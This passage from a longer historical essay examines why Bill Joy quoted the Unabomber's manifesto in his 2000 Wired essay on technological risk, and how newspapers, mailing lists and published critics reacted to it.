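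The most enthusiastic of these readers was Michael A. Weinstein, a political scientist at Purdue University, who wrote a newspaper opinion piece while Kaczynski was still a suspect. He had at first ignored the manifesto because political theorists learn to be skeptical of ideas that circulate only because force is behind them. Then a student urged him to read it and a colleague gave him a copy. He decided it was the most profound work of social theory he had read in the Clinton era. Weinstein reacted first as Molly did and then as Kurzweil did, although the text changed his mind, not the bombings.

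He also admitted that its central prediction, that manufactured beings would replace humans, was already familiar from science fiction, academic theory and the writings of other neo-Luddites. Kurzweil could therefore have found a similar warning elsewhere. Weinstein thought Kaczynski's "unblinking realism" set him apart.

Weinstein's reading exposes a weakness in Kurzweil's reply to the manifesto. Kurzweil writes that Kaczynski advocates "a simple return to nature", and that this is impossible because there are too many people and too little nature left. Weinstein, following Sale, thought the talk of wild nature was propaganda meant to win support for dismantling industry. He expected the result to be a society like the Roman Empire or medieval Europe. Fleming notes that scholars still disagree about how sincere Kaczynski's appeal to nature was. But Kurzweil's point about population holds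 on either reading, and Weinstein himself accepted that most people could not survive for long in a pre-industrial society.

### Why the book caused less of a stir

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* had many hostile readers. In The New York Review of Books, Searle accused Kurzweil of confusing the simulation of a mind with a real one. Dewdney, in his debate with Sawyer, called the book an engine of "adolescent adventurism". Stephen Talbott, a critic of technology, complained in *Where Shall the Mind Look for Itself?* (1999) that reviewer after reviewer had treated Kurzweil's predictions with respect. None of these pieces mentions Kaczynski. Talbott's omission is the most significant, because Molly thought the quotation would damage the cause of people like him.

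The Christian Science Monitor's *Mapping the pace of artificial intelligence*, a review from March 1999, does mention the manifesto. The reviewer, David Nartonis, reprinted without objection Kurzweil's judgment that Kaczynski makes "a compelling case" about the damage from industrialization but has no workable alternative. Others may have complained about the passage, but in these four reviews, the critics who were looking for faults found others more important.

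Kurzweil thought Joy's essay set off a "firestorm" because Joy was an "arch-technologist" sounding the alarm about technology. He compared the attention to what the financier George Soros got for criticizing capitalism, and in 2002 he put the number of articles about the essay at about ten thousand. Virginia Postrel, in *Joy, to the World*, attributed much of the attention to Joy's celebrity and Wired's "hype machine". Both were explaining the attention to the whole essay, but a quotation in a widely discussed magazine cover story will attract more complaints than the same quotation deep inside a 388-page book.

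The two men also used the passage for different purposes. Kurzweil rejected Kaczynski's remedy within a few paragraphs and then predicted a splendid future for machines, so readers were unlikely to mistake him for a sympathizer, whereas Joy was calling for limits on technology. Nartonis's calm review fits this explanation, since it mentioned Kaczynski only as an example of the resistance to technology that Kurzweil considered futile.

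## Why did Bill Joy use it?

Joy said he printed the passage because he saw some merit in its reasoning and felt he had to confront it, although Kaczynski, its author, had maimed a friend of his. He also wanted to startle readers, so he let them take in the argument before revealing who wrote it. He then presented Kaczynski both as someone who had noticed one danger and as an example of another. In later interviews he stood by the essay but wished web readers could tell more easily which words were Kaczynski's.

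### The reasons he gave

Joy calls Kaczynski "clearly a Luddite" but adds that saying so does not dismiss his argument. He found it hard to admit that he saw "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage", and he writes, "I felt compelled to confront it." He was granting some merit only to the three quoted paragraphs of the manifesto.

News reports soon left out the qualifications in Joy's statement. Markoff quoted the sentence but stopped before "in this single passage". A Washington Post story by Joel Garreau, reprinted in Atlee's *Are we awake yet?* (2000), described Joy as "essentially agreeing, to his horror, with a core argument of the Unabomber", namely that advanced technology threatens the human species. The passage makes a narrower argument, and Joy had not said he essentially agreed with it.

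Joy also writes that he is "no apologist for Kaczynski", whose actions he considers "murderous and, in my view, criminally insane". The insanity judgment was Joy's own, since the court had accepted a guilty plea. He mentions that one of the bombs gravely injured his friend Gelernter, and that he, like many of his colleagues, felt he could easily have been the next target. These remarks make clear that he did not sympathize with the bomber. They also make his admission more believable, because his fear gave him reason to dismiss the passage, but they don't show that he was right about it.

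Joy agrees with Gelernter in a footnote that the newspapers should not have published the manifesto, yet he reprints part of it himself. This is slightly awkward but consistent, because the newspapers had to decide whether to give in to a threat, and by 2000 Kaczynski was in prison. Gelernter was not entirely sure of his answer. In the lines Joy quotes from the memoir *Drawing Life* (1997), Gelernter adds that he was glad nobody had asked him, and then, "I guess." Joy does not say whether he asked Gelernter before printing the passage.

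In a 2011 interview with the Computer History Museum, Joy gave a more general reason for writing the essay. He recalled that there was a lot of "utopianism around" in 2000, and that although people had written a great deal in the 1950s about the dangers of technology, "the conversation had gone cold." He outlined a story while helping with an Aspen Institute project on global poverty, and took it to the editor of Wired because he needed help to tell it "in a certain way". He did not say whether he or the editor decided to put Kaczynski's words so near the start.

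Joy had already given the same warning without quoting Kaczynski. In October 1999 he spoke briefly at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which had just elected him a member. The printed talk, Joy (2000), in *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads*, covers small groups armed with powerful technologies and the need to decide what humanity wants to become. It cites Drexler, Kurzweil, Moravec and the biotechnology critic Jeremy Rifkin, but not Kaczynski, although Joy had read the passage a year earlier. The Academy's editor described the Wired essay as an expanded version of the talk. A short ceremonial speech has less room for long quotations, but Joy evidently did not think his case depended on quoting Kaczynski.

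The passage made the essay harder to ignore. In *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (Reiss, 2003), a Wired interview, Joy said his biggest worry in 2000 had been that people weren't paying attention. He said he had left out a set of solutions partly because the essay "wouldn't have been as striking" with one. That remark was not about Kaczynski, but a writer who thought this way would have seen the value of a memorable opening.

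### Reading first, learning the author later

Joy followed Kurzweil's book in surprising readers by quoting the passage before naming its author. He tried this on his friends and then on the readers of Wired, who learned the name in the first sentence after the passage.

Joy never says what he saw in his friends' faces. The only response he describes in detail came from Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer whose knowledge of science he respected more than anyone's. Joy flew to Los Angeles to have dinner with Hillis and his wife, and went through the passages that disturbed him. Hillis answered Kurzweil's forecast that people would merge with robots by saying that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. But gradual change that people get used to is the danger in the drift argument, so his reassurance came close to restating the problem. Joy does not point this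 out. He concludes only that Hillis, unlike him, was at peace with the risks.

Delayed attribution lets readers judge the passage before they know who wrote it. Readers who find it sensible and then recoil at Kaczynski's name know that the name caused the recoil, because the words have not changed. This is a useful check on the habit of rejecting an argument because of who made it.

Showing someone the passage without naming its author is a poor test of whether the argument is sound. Someone who reads 600 words at a friend's request, with the friend watching, may accept a weak argument. He may notice only on a second reading that the elite in the passage never has to face an election. Learning that Kaczynski wrote it is useful if it makes him read the passage again. It also gives him relevant context missing from the excerpt, since these paragraphs come from a case for overthrowing industrial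 society.

Joy also risked making readers feel tricked, and they might then remember the trick better than the argument. Within days of publication, The Register (2000), a technology news site, complained that "sensationalists" had pounced on the quotation although Joy's main concern was self-replication.

### From dependence to accidents

After the disclaimers, Joy reads the passage as a description of unintended consequences, which he connects to Murphy's law that anything that can go wrong will. His examples are bacteria that became resistant to antibiotics because doctors overused them, mosquitoes that became resistant to the DDT that health campaigns sprayed against malaria, and malaria parasites that became resistant to several drugs. He attributes such surprises to complex systems, where the parts affect each other and any change spreads in ways that are hard to predict.

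Murphy's law does not fit the passage well, because Kaczynski's machines do not go wrong. People come to depend on them because they keep making better decisions than people do. Antibiotics are a better comparison, because a prescription can help one patient while adding slightly to the resistance that later patients will face, much as each handover in the town's waterworks made it harder to go back. But Joy emphasizes how hard such results are to predict, not how reasonable each step looked. This shifts the subject from dependence, which concerns Kaczynski, to accidents, which are closer to Joy's own subject. If a laboratory released gray goo by mistake, that would be an unintended consequence in Joy's sense, but it would not involve gradual dependence.

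Joy then turns to Moravec, whose book *Robot* gave him more material to try out on his friends. The extract he prints begins with an analogy to South America, which once had marsupial versions of rats, deer and tigers. When the isthmus of Panama rose and joined the two continents, slightly more efficient placental mammals came down from the north and eliminated nearly all the marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec expects robots to do the same to people in a completely free market.

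Moravec's forecast supports only part of Kaczynski's argument, although Joy calls it "surprisingly supportive". Like Kaczynski, Moravec predicts that people would become superfluous, and the taxes he suggests for supporting them in comfort resemble the care that Kaczynski expects from a kindly elite. But in Moravec's forecast people lose out because robot industries outbid them. That could happen without people first handing over decisions to the robots or coming to depend on them, so the forecast doesn't support Kaczynski's argument that people would drift into dependence on machines.

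The Moravec extract was still useful to Joy because Moravec was a founder of what Joy describes as the world's largest robotics research program, and was helping to build the machines he expected to replace people. Anyone who read both Kaczynski and Moravec could not dismiss the gloomy forecast as something only an enemy of technology would believe. But Joy could have made that point by quoting Moravec alone, without having to address Kaczynski's murders.

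### The other use of Kaczynski

Joy returns to Kaczynski a few paragraphs later, this time as an example of a dangerous individual. He was reminded of Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague* when thinking about Kaczynski, Kurzweil and Moravec. In the novel, a molecular biologist, driven insane by the murder of his family, takes revenge by releasing a plague. Joy adds in parentheses, "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist." Soon afterwards he warns of the "surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals".

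Kaczynski himself illustrates this danger much better than the three paragraphs Joy quotes. He was clever and patient, he worked alone, and he was willing to kill strangers for an idea. He killed three people in 17 years, and the number was not higher largely because he had to build each bomb by hand and each could explode only once. Joy feared what someone like him could do with a weapon that copied itself. He could have made this point from the history of the bombings, without quoting the manifesto.

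The two uses do not contradict each other, because someone can be right about one danger and be an example of another. But the reader has to see the same man first as a reasoner worth hearing and then as the madman in a plague novel. The harms are also opposite in kind, since the passage describes people who mean no harm losing control over many years, while the novel describes one man doing enormous harm on purpose.

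Joy was inconsistent about whether deliberate harm or accidents worried him more. He told Garreau that if nobody acted, there was a very high risk of "one crazy person doing something very bad". In Salon's *Killjoy*, an April 2000 interview, he feared that within 20 or 30 years "crazy people" would design new diseases on their own computers, and said he was not worried about commercial companies. But Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy*, from the same year, quotes him as less concerned about a "James Bond megalomaniac" than about a normal business venture with a disastrous result that nobody foresaw. By 2011 he had settled on deliberate harm. He told the Computer History Museum that the Wired article had been about "a small number of individuals doing terrorism", which describes Kaczynski's crimes but leaves out his argument.

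Moravec answered this part of the warning at a Stanford symposium on April 1, 2000, where Joy also spoke. The computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter had organized it. In the transcript, organism.earth's *Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100*, Moravec takes Kaczynski as proof that people can use technology "to do ridiculous things", but argues that societies develop defenses against such people, as bodies developed immune systems. He says that anybody can learn to make dynamite, and the world has survived it. If someone released an engineered disease, he says, a thousand times as many people would work to fight it as had worked to create it.

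The comparison with dynamite leaves out self-replication, the property that frightened Joy most. People can share the recipe for dynamite, but an explosion doesn't spread from person to person as a contagious disease does. Such a disease could cross the world before Moravec's thousandfold army found a treatment. Joy also overstated his side when he told Walker that defense "has to be perfect", since societies have survived many epidemics without stopping every infection. Moravec used one of Joy's own points to argue against relinquishment. He put the chance of stopping the new technologies at "essentially zero" because they need no rare materials and give companies an advantage over their competitors.

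### Revolution or inspection

In the middle of the essay, Joy tells the story of his career, from reading science fiction as a child to his work at Sun, and then writes, "I trust it is clear that I am not a Luddite." He believes that the Industrial Revolution "has immeasurably improved everyone's life". Kaczynski calls the same revolution a disaster for the human race in the first sentence of his manifesto.

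Joy uses the word Luddite again when he discusses genetically modified crops. He quotes a newspaper headline predicting rice with built-in vitamin A "unless the Luddites win". He asks whether his friends Amory and Hunter Lovins, who had criticized such crops, are Luddites, and answers, "Certainly not." Although he had said that the label was no reason to dismiss Kaczynski's argument, he took care to reject it for his friends and himself. He probably expected readers to be more willing than he was to dismiss an argument because of the label.

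Joy and Kaczynski both want people to have less of certain kinds of knowledge. Kaczynski would burn technical books to stop survivors from rebuilding industry, while Joy would persuade scientists not to make some discoveries. But Kaczynski needs governments, companies and laboratories to collapse, and Joy needs them to work better than they ever have. Countries would have to keep their treaties, and new intellectual property rules would have to protect whatever inspectors saw inside companies.

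Joy looked for models in the history of nuclear weapons. In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed that countries hand over their nuclear weapons work to an international agency. The plan that grew out of it failed at the United Nations, but Joy counted the proposal as a form of relinquishment. He wanted scientists to follow the physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the first atomic bomb and 50 years later called on all scientists to stop work on weapons of mass destruction. He also thought that abolishing nuclear weapons could help build "a habit of relinquishing dangerous technologies", and that cutting the world's stock to 100 weapons would be enough to remove the threat of extinction.

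All this would take some freedom away from individuals, as Joy admitted more bluntly in his talks and interviews than in the essay. He told Salon that individuals "can't be free to use anything that's that powerful", so someone would have to restrict their actions, their information or their tools. He wondered about secret patents, then worried that the idea "sounds like Kafka". Castillo's *Chief Sun Scientist Worries About Technology's Effects*, published in Harvard's student newspaper, reports a speech he gave there in May 2000. He said that the law might have to distinguish speech from weapons once computer code could be a weapon, and that "We may have to amend the Constitution." Kaczynski, whose main complaint was that large organizations already regulate everyone's life, would have seen Joy's remedy as strengthening the system he wanted to destroy.

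Some readers doubted that Joy could keep the two remedies separate. The day after the magazine went on sale, Finney (2000) pointed out in an email, *Re: Luddites are everywhere!*, that Joy expected the human race to be destroyed if it stayed on its present path. From that perspective, Finney wrote, bombing campaigns like Kaczynski's "could be considered completely justified".

This does not follow from the size of the danger alone. Even someone sure that extinction is coming needs a reason to think that bombs would prevent it and that nothing less violent would. Kaczynski's bombs did not halt any of the fields Joy worried about. Joy's plan also depends on scientists trusting inspectors and reporting their colleagues' dangerous work, and a campaign of murder against scientists would make them more secretive. Finney's objection does show why Joy had to offer a peaceful remedy that could plausibly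 work. Readers who think treaties and oaths are hopeless are left with a terrifying forecast and no acceptable response to it.

### What Joy said afterwards

By October 2000 Joy was giving at least one public talk a week on the subject, according to Dixon (2000) in *Manifest Technology*. He seems to have switched from quoting Kaczynski to quoting Einstein. He told Garreau that he meant his warning to recall Einstein's 1939 letter alerting President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb. The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), an account by someone who attended the Stanford symposium, says he quoted a letter of Einstein's in full. Castillo lists Einstein, Aristotle and Asimov among the thinkers he quoted at Harvard. Neither Castillo's report nor the Salon interview mentions Kaczynski. Einstein was a more respectable authority, but his 1939 letter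 is an odd model for a call to hold back, since it urged the government to speed up research on uranium.

Joy returned to the quotation in his 2003 interview with Reiss, published three months after Joy left Sun. Reiss teased him that the future did need people, because someone had to write the software. Joy replied that the title was Wired's, not his, and added, "But I stand by everything I wrote." He only wished that people reading the essay on the web could tell more easily when he was quoting someone else, "the Unabomber, for instance". Joy, who had helped to build the internet, joked that he was "hoist by my own device".

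He had good reason to complain. In the text of Wired's web page, as saved in June 2021, Joy introduces the passage with a colon but no quotation marks. Readers could easily take the heading "The New Luddite Challenge" for the start of a new section in Joy's own voice, which helps to explain Kilty's mistake about it. They have to rely on indentation or a change of type, and these can disappear when people copy the text. A post on the blog Afflictor reproduces all three paragraphs and introduces them as the "Ray Kurzweil writing" that spurred Joy to write his essay.

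The web was only part of the problem. Joy wanted readers to know they were reading a quotation before they learned whose it was, and he relied on them to keep reading until he named the author. Anyone who skimmed the page or copied only the passage could miss the name.

Joy told Reiss that very few of the criticisms had been well considered, and that the most interesting ones were about what people should do. He had published a short list of suggestions in The Washington Post soon after the essay and wished it had received more attention. He had also written two book manuscripts. The first was a wake-up call, which he thought nobody needed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The second offered remedies, but he held it back because he was not satisfied with them. He still wanted an oath for scientists and a leading role for international organizations, but he now said that scientific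 communities should police themselves and that he was not asking the government to do it. This was a retreat from the essay, in which an oath was only one part of a system of inspection.

Joy stood by his warning. *How much do we need to know?* (Huang, 2006), an interview in New Scientist, summarized his message as a call to limit access to information and technologies that could give malign individuals unprecedented power. Joy did not say in any of these interviews that he was sorry to have quoted Kaczynski. When the Computer History Museum asked about his regrets in 2011, he talked about Java, which he wished more programmers had used.

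By then Joy was investing in renewable energy. He found policy work depressing and did not think he was good at it. In an interview that Afflictor excerpts, the journalist Steven Levy later asked him whether he thought AI was a threat to humanity. "Funny, I wrote about that a long time ago," Joy said. He still saw ethical risks and danger in AI, though he seemed more troubled by new tools for editing genes. "I don't know how to slow the thing down," he said, so he had decided to spend his time creating things people needed.

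## How did critics, readers and the press react in 2000?

Many people attacked Joy's essay in 2000, but hardly any are on record attacking him for quoting Kaczynski. Most of the anger was about Joy's proposal of relinquishment, which critics expected to require worldwide surveillance and keep poor people poor. The first news reports contained a few lines at most about Kaczynski, and one newspaper didn't mention him. The harshest comparison between the two men came from a reader who hated Joy's proposal. Most of the letters Wired printed were friendly.

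### How the newspapers handled Kaczynski

Garreau wrote the first report, which ran on page A15 of The Washington Post on Sunday, March 12, two days before Wired put the essay on the web. The headline was "From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction". The first three paragraphs covered the prediction, Joy's standing in the industry and Joy's comparison of his warning to Einstein's letter about the atomic bomb. Garreau's exaggerated statement that Joy agreed with the Unabomber appeared prominently, in the fourth paragraph. That was the story's only sentence about Kaczynski, and Garreau did not mention that the Post had printed the manifesto. He ended the story by asking how Joy would personally stop the technologies he feared. Joy said that Sun had always struggled with being "an ethical innovator", and then, "I'm trailing off here."

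In The New York Times the next day, Markoff called Joy "an unlikely prophet" and first mentioned Kaczynski about two thirds of the way through the article, after genetics, nanotechnology and Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*. He wrote that Joy believed the nation's technologists had not adequately addressed the issues Kaczynski raised. He then quoted Joy's condemnation of the murders, followed by Joy's admission that Kaczynski's reasoning had some merit.

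Reuters, the news agency, mentioned Kaczynski once, near the end of its report. Under the subheading "Kaczynski's ideas", it noted in a single clause that the Unabomber shared part of Joy's darker vision. The Globe and Mail's *Technology close to being out of control, respected Silicon Valley figure writes* (2000) is nearly the same text without the subheading or the clause. The paper also dropped the closing paragraphs, on the Pugwash conferences where scientists discuss nuclear weapons, so an editor was probably just cutting for length. The cut suggests that the editor didn't see the quotation as a scandal, since the clause would then have been worth keeping.

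Television gave Joy a much larger audience. According to *Sun Rises Over Aspen's Bill Joy*, a short item on Colorado's technology business, he appeared on NPR, Charlie Rose, CNN, Good Morning America, CNBC, Fox News and Canada's CBC between March 13 and 17. Postrel quotes Charles Gibson telling Good Morning America viewers that people were comparing the article to Einstein's 1939 letter, and she points out that the comparison was Joy's own. Garreau's story had mentioned both Einstein and the Unabomber, and Gibson used the Einstein comparison in his introduction.

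The comparison to Einstein annoyed at least one reader more than the mention of Kaczynski did. In *Bill Joy*, a message to the Extropians mailing list, Fehlinger (2000) said he had seen only the stories in the Times and the Post. Both mention Kaczynski, but Fehlinger was irritated by the "sanctimonious self-aggrandizement" of comparing oneself to Einstein. He wondered when Joy, whose text editor he used every day, had acquired that kind of authority.

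People in the computer industry had other objections. Nathan Myhrvold, who was on leave as Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Markoff that people had always made apocalyptic predictions about technology because "change frightens them." Reuters found executives at an industry conference in Arizona divided. Steve Kirsch, the founder of the search company Infoseek, thought that some research was moving too slowly and that government restrictions on embryonic stem cells would lead to deaths. Steve Larsen of Net Perceptions, which made personalization software, thought Joy was "right on the mark" about technologists who never study the long-range effects of their work. None of their quoted remarks mentions Kaczynski.

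The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us*, published on March 17, complained that "sensationalists", "or perhaps Sun's business rivals", had pounced on the quotation, but it did not name any. A competitor would have had a motive to connect Sun's chief scientist with a murderer. Myhrvold's employer was one of Sun's main competitors, yet he made no such connection in the remarks Markoff used. The complaint is decent evidence that some people were making a fuss about the quotation within days, though it doesn't show how many there were or what they said. The Register itself thought the essay was a landmark and "well worth reading", but it doubted that Joy's inspections would be practical and was cynical about whether a robotic world was possible "in our lifetimes, if at all".

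### The angriest readers

The Extropians mailing list was a forum for technology enthusiasts, many of whom looked forward to the machines that Joy feared, so they had more reason than most readers to use Kaczynski against him. Late on March 13, Clark (2000), in *Luddites are everywhere!*, told the list about Joy's article, which he had not expected to find in Wired. He wrote that Joy expressed sympathy for "the ideas if not the methods" of Kaczynski and then advised limiting the pursuit of knowledge. Clark considered this "pretty standard Luddite stuff", but found it bizarre and a little sad that it came from a founder of Sun.

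Clark's summary is brief but mostly fair, since he separates the ideas from the methods. But like Garreau, he didn't mention that Joy saw merit in only one passage.

Replies came within hours. Mike Lorrey supposed that Joy was entering his dotage. Ken Clements, who had read the essay, expected it to be "a watershed event". Max More, president of the Extropy Institute, had not read it yet, but he described a discussion on a private Wired mailing list that included Joy. The writer Charles Platt was criticizing the magazine for publishing the piece, and Howard Rheingold, Stewart Brand and Paul Saffo, well-known commentators on technology, had replied. Platt is the only named person known to have objected to publication in those weeks. More did not give Platt's reasons, and Platt may have objected to the quotation, the argument or just the length.

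Hal Finney posted the list's fullest attack on the essay a little after midnight on March 14. He called it a one-sided polemic disguised by its calm style. He thought Moravec's forecast that robots would drive people out of the economy ignored comparative advantage, the economists' reason for expecting that people would still find some work. On nanotechnology, he thought that an effective gray goo would be hard to design and that comparable technology could defeat it. His main complaint was that Joy wanted universal monitoring without discussing its dangers, and did not discuss the poor people who would suffer and die if technological development and economic growth stopped. Finney suggested that Joy, who was probably worth hundreds of millions of dollars, should give his wealth away and spend a few years as a subsistence farmer in Zaire before lecturing anyone about growth.

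Finney also compared the essay to the recent panic over Y2K, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. He admitted that he had been fooled because he had paid attention to the stakes and not the odds, and he thought Joy was making the same mistake. The comparison is fair as a warning against arguing from stakes alone. Unlike Joy's dangers, though, Y2K had a fixed date and known faults that programmers could repair beforehand.

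In this long message, Kaczynski's name appears only in the lines Finney copied from Clark. Eleven hours later, after other members had begun to discuss the Unabomber, Finney compared Joy with Kaczynski and concluded that the two men were "not so different, after all." Besides arguing that Joy's premises could justify bombing, he wrote that Kaczynski's problem was that he had been "ineffective", while Joy was thinking bigger. According to Finney, Joy wanted a surveillance state beyond anything in history, and his program would condemn billions of people to poverty. "Next to Bill Joy, Kaczynski was a piker", he wrote, meaning a small-time operator.

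Finney's comparison is the most hostile recorded comment about Joy and Kaczynski from 2000. He was angry about relinquishment, and did not complain that Joy had printed a murderer's words or been callous toward the victims. But he probably would not have thought of the comparison if Joy had not brought Kaczynski into the essay.

The insult also depends on reading Joy uncharitably, since he wanted to give up only the most dangerous parts of three fields. But he wrote that people should look for outlets beyond "the culture of perpetual economic growth", a line Finney quoted, and he did not say how much growth he was willing to give up.

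List members went on arguing about Kaczynski for more than three weeks. One member, whose words another participant quoted on April 7, found it curious that people were shocked to agree with Kaczynski, and asked whether they would be shocked if he had written that the sun would rise tomorrow. Dan Fabulich answered that the beliefs Kaczynski shared with Joy, unlike a belief about the sunrise, were part of the cause of the bombings. Peter McCluskey suggested that people who are quick to say they disagree with Kaczynski either could not be trusted to tell his reasonable arguments from his unreasonable ones or lacked a reputation that would let others trust them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known advocates of halting AI development, proposed a simpler explanation on March 21: "You are only allowed to say bad things about bad guys."

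These messages show that the quotation made some readers uncomfortable, as Joy had intended. But the members were debating what a reader should do when a murderer makes a reasonable point. Nobody in these exchanges demanded an apology from Joy or Wired.

Readers elsewhere were calmer. Trei (2000), in *Bill Joy suggests limits to freedom and research*, assured subscribers to Politech, a list about politics and technology, that Joy was not a nut and that the article was important. He worried that it was "manna from heaven" for people who wanted to tighten control over everyone else and restrict privacy and anonymity. Trei did not mention Kaczynski. On Nettime, a list for critics of internet culture, Cisler (2000), in *Bill Joy on the threats of technology*, noted that Joy "comments quite a bit on Ted Kaczynski", along with Kurzweil and Moravec, and recommended the essay because of who had written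 it. He did not think the remark about Kaczynski needed explaining or excusing.

A week later, members of the discussion site MetaFilter posted eight comments on the essay. They argued mostly about whether a lone hacker could get the equipment for nanotechnology. One member, who had studied the manifesto in a class, called Kaczynski a "nutter", though an intelligent one, and said the manifesto had some gems among the rubbish. He asked why so many people were depressed if technology had really improved life. The member who had started the thread took his side, and another answered his question. No one in the thread objected to the quotation.

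### The published critics

Postrel, a former editor of the libertarian magazine Reason and its editor-at-large at the time, wrote the best-known attack. She mentions the Unabomber twice, both times in passing. She lists among Joy's fears that we will depend on robots and "essentially bore ourselves to death", and adds in parentheses that he "snagged" the scenario from the Unabomber's manifesto. Later she paraphrases his fear of dangerous individuals as a fear that the Unabomber of the future will be a molecular biologist. "Snagged" is a little disdainful, but she does not say Joy should have left the passage out.

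Her summary of the passage is also wrong, because Kaczynski raises boredom in his scenario of a kindly elite, not in the one about dependence on machines. She evidently did not think the passage was important enough to describe carefully, although linking Joy's essay to a terrorist would have been an easy way to discredit it, and she despised it. She even repeatedly called the essay a "manifesto" without drawing the obvious parallel with Kaczynski's.

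Postrel attacked relinquishment as "breathtakingly naive, blinkered, and totalitarian". She thought the press was excited by it because "A scientist was saying we should stop scientific research." Her best argument starts from Joy's own premise that GNR needs only knowledge. If so, anyone might be working on it, and inspectors would have to watch "every garage, every basement, every bathroom" on a planet of six billion people. Joy had proposed inspecting companies and laboratories, which would do little to stop the lone madman he feared. Postrel added that governments would want the weapons, poor countries would want the wealth, and some rich people would always pay for research that might let them live longer.

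She also answered Joy's favorite precedent, the United States' decision to give up biological weapons, by noting that the country kept the Centers for Disease Control and went on inoculating its troops. She concluded that a society unable to foresee every danger should learn as much as it can, so that it has many ways to recover. This is a real alternative to Joy's plan, though it assumes that some people survive the first disaster.

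In *Tidings of Joy (NOT)*, James Woudhuysen (2000), a British writer on design and technology, pays more attention to the quotation. He first makes fun of the famous friends and thinkers Joy names in support of his thesis. He then writes that Joy "does something more remarkable as well" by opening with a long quotation from the Unabomber. He carefully notes Joy's disgust at the murders, says that Joy sees only "some merit" in the theory, and quotes the sentence about drifting into dependence. He dismisses this part of the essay with a joke, "So far, so Terminator 2", and moves on to what he considers Joy's central argument.

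He objects to that argument because Joy treats anything possible as bound to happen and forgets the designers, labor and investment needed to turn a discovery into a product. Chip factories alone were going to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so he did not believe that machines would soon make everything for nearly nothing. He answers the worry about dependence by saying that people have relied more and more on machines since ancient times, "and a good thing too". This is close to Kilty's reply and has the same weakness. He calls Joy's appeal for limits on knowledge "a summons to ignorance".

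Woudhuysen later became harsher about the quotation. In an introduction he added to his 2000 article years afterwards, prompted by a television series about the hunt for Kaczynski, he describes Joy's essay as "complete with a friendly reference to the Unabomber". The original article had recorded Joy's disgust. Readers who relied on the introduction would overestimate how shocked Woudhuysen was in 2000.

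In April, Brown and Duguid (2000) published a more sympathetic reply in The Industry Standard, a magazine about the internet business. John Seely Brown was chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid studied social and cultural questions at Berkeley. They thought everyone needed to listen to Joy, who could see a "juggernaut" of new technology coming but could not see any controls on it. But they argued that this did not mean the juggernaut was uncontrollable. In a later version, in *The Invisible Future*, they call him "clearly no Luddite", though they say Luddites may have jumped gleefully on his bandwagon.

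Others continued to call Joy a Luddite. In June 2001, attendees at the Extropy Institute's conference in San Jose heard about a new group, the Progress Action Coalition, which planned to defend technology against its opponents. Angelica (2001) reported in *Techies vs. Neo-Luddites* that its director, the artist Natasha Vita-More, wanted to take on neo-Luddites ranging from Joy to Greenpeace and the foundation run by Jeremy Rifkin. Joy's denial that he was a Luddite had evidently not persuaded her. But she grouped him with environmental campaigners, and his call to give up research was enough to put him among them.

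### The readers who welcomed the essay

In its July issue, Wired gave about ten pages to responses from 85 readers. A member of the Extropians list described them on June 14 in a post headed *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000). He had expected readers to "rake Joy over the coals as we have done here" and was disappointed to find most of the responses generally favorable. At the least, they applauded Joy and Wired for opening a public discussion, and many agreed with "Joy's (and the Unabomber's) forebodings".

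The eighty-five letters may not represent readers' reactions overall, because Wired selected them and had every reason to make its own cover story look important. But the post's writer was hoping to find hostile letters, and he had Kaczynski in mind, since he mentions the Unabomber. If many of the letters had complained about the quotation, he would probably have said so. Instead, he reports letters from readers who shared the Unabomber's fears.

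He was struck that even well-known advocates of technology had something good to say. The novelist Bruce Sterling thought it healthy for an "ubergeek" to step up to the podium "like a responsible adult" with a moral crisis and a personal confession. He added jokingly that one should always have the moral crisis first. The computer book publisher Tim O'Reilly was more solemn. He recalled that when the painter Sir Joshua Reynolds repudiated a lifetime of academic art in his farewell speech to the Academy, Edmund Burke rose from the audience and said, "I've heard an angel speak." O'Reilly wished that political leaders would be as moved by Joy's words.

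Kurzweil also wrote in, saying that he and Joy both wanted technology to advance and took its dangers seriously. Any disagreement, he said, was over the "granularity" of relinquishment, meaning how broad the forbidden areas should be. He argued that if governments banned whole fields, research would continue underground, and the least responsible people, such as terrorists, would have all the expertise. Narrower limits could give people time to develop defenses. This position is hard to reconcile with his book, where he had agreed with Kaczynski that people cannot keep the good parts of technology without the bad.

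The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge liked the idea of granularity, but he noted that some kinds of relinquishment might need enforcers who kept the technology everyone else had given up. He thought those kinds were probably bad. The Extropian who copied out these letters was gloomier. He predicted that "relinquishment" would become the buzzword of the century, and he wondered what Greenpeace or the Moral Majority, a conservative Christian group, would want people to relinquish next. None of the four letters he quotes mentions Kaczynski, and his own closing complaint is only about relinquishment.

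Praise also came from outside the computer world. Woudhuysen reports that the educationalist Howard Gardner called the essay "courageous" and admired Joy's humility. Woudhuysen thought Gardner spoke for many. The interest lasted for months. In July, Karin (2000), the director of a national supercomputing partnership, wrote that the article was still "getting a lot of buzz". In November, according to Kilty, the media magazine Brill's Content put Joy on its list of influential people because of the essay. This honor, eight months after the essay appeared, suggests that quoting a terrorist had not disgraced him.

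### How much outrage was there?

The table sets out how thirteen news reports, articles and online discussions treated Kaczynski.

| Source | What it did with Kaczynski | View of the essay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Garreau | One sentence, in the fourth paragraph | News report |
| Markoff | About two thirds of the way down, with Joy's condemnation first | News report |
| Reuters | One clause near the end | News report, with mixed reactions |
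| The Globe and Mail | No mention | Nearly the same report |
| Clark | Joy sympathizes with his ideas, though not his methods | Standard Luddism from a surprising author |
| Finney | No mention at first, then "not so different" from Joy | One-sided, with a ruinous remedy |
| Trei | No mention | Important, but useful to people who want more control |
| Cisler | Neutral mention | Worth reading |
| The Register | Complains that others seized on the quotation | A landmark, with a doubtful remedy |
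| MetaFilter | One commenter finds "gems" in the manifesto | Divided |
| Postrel | Two passing mentions | Naive and totalitarian |
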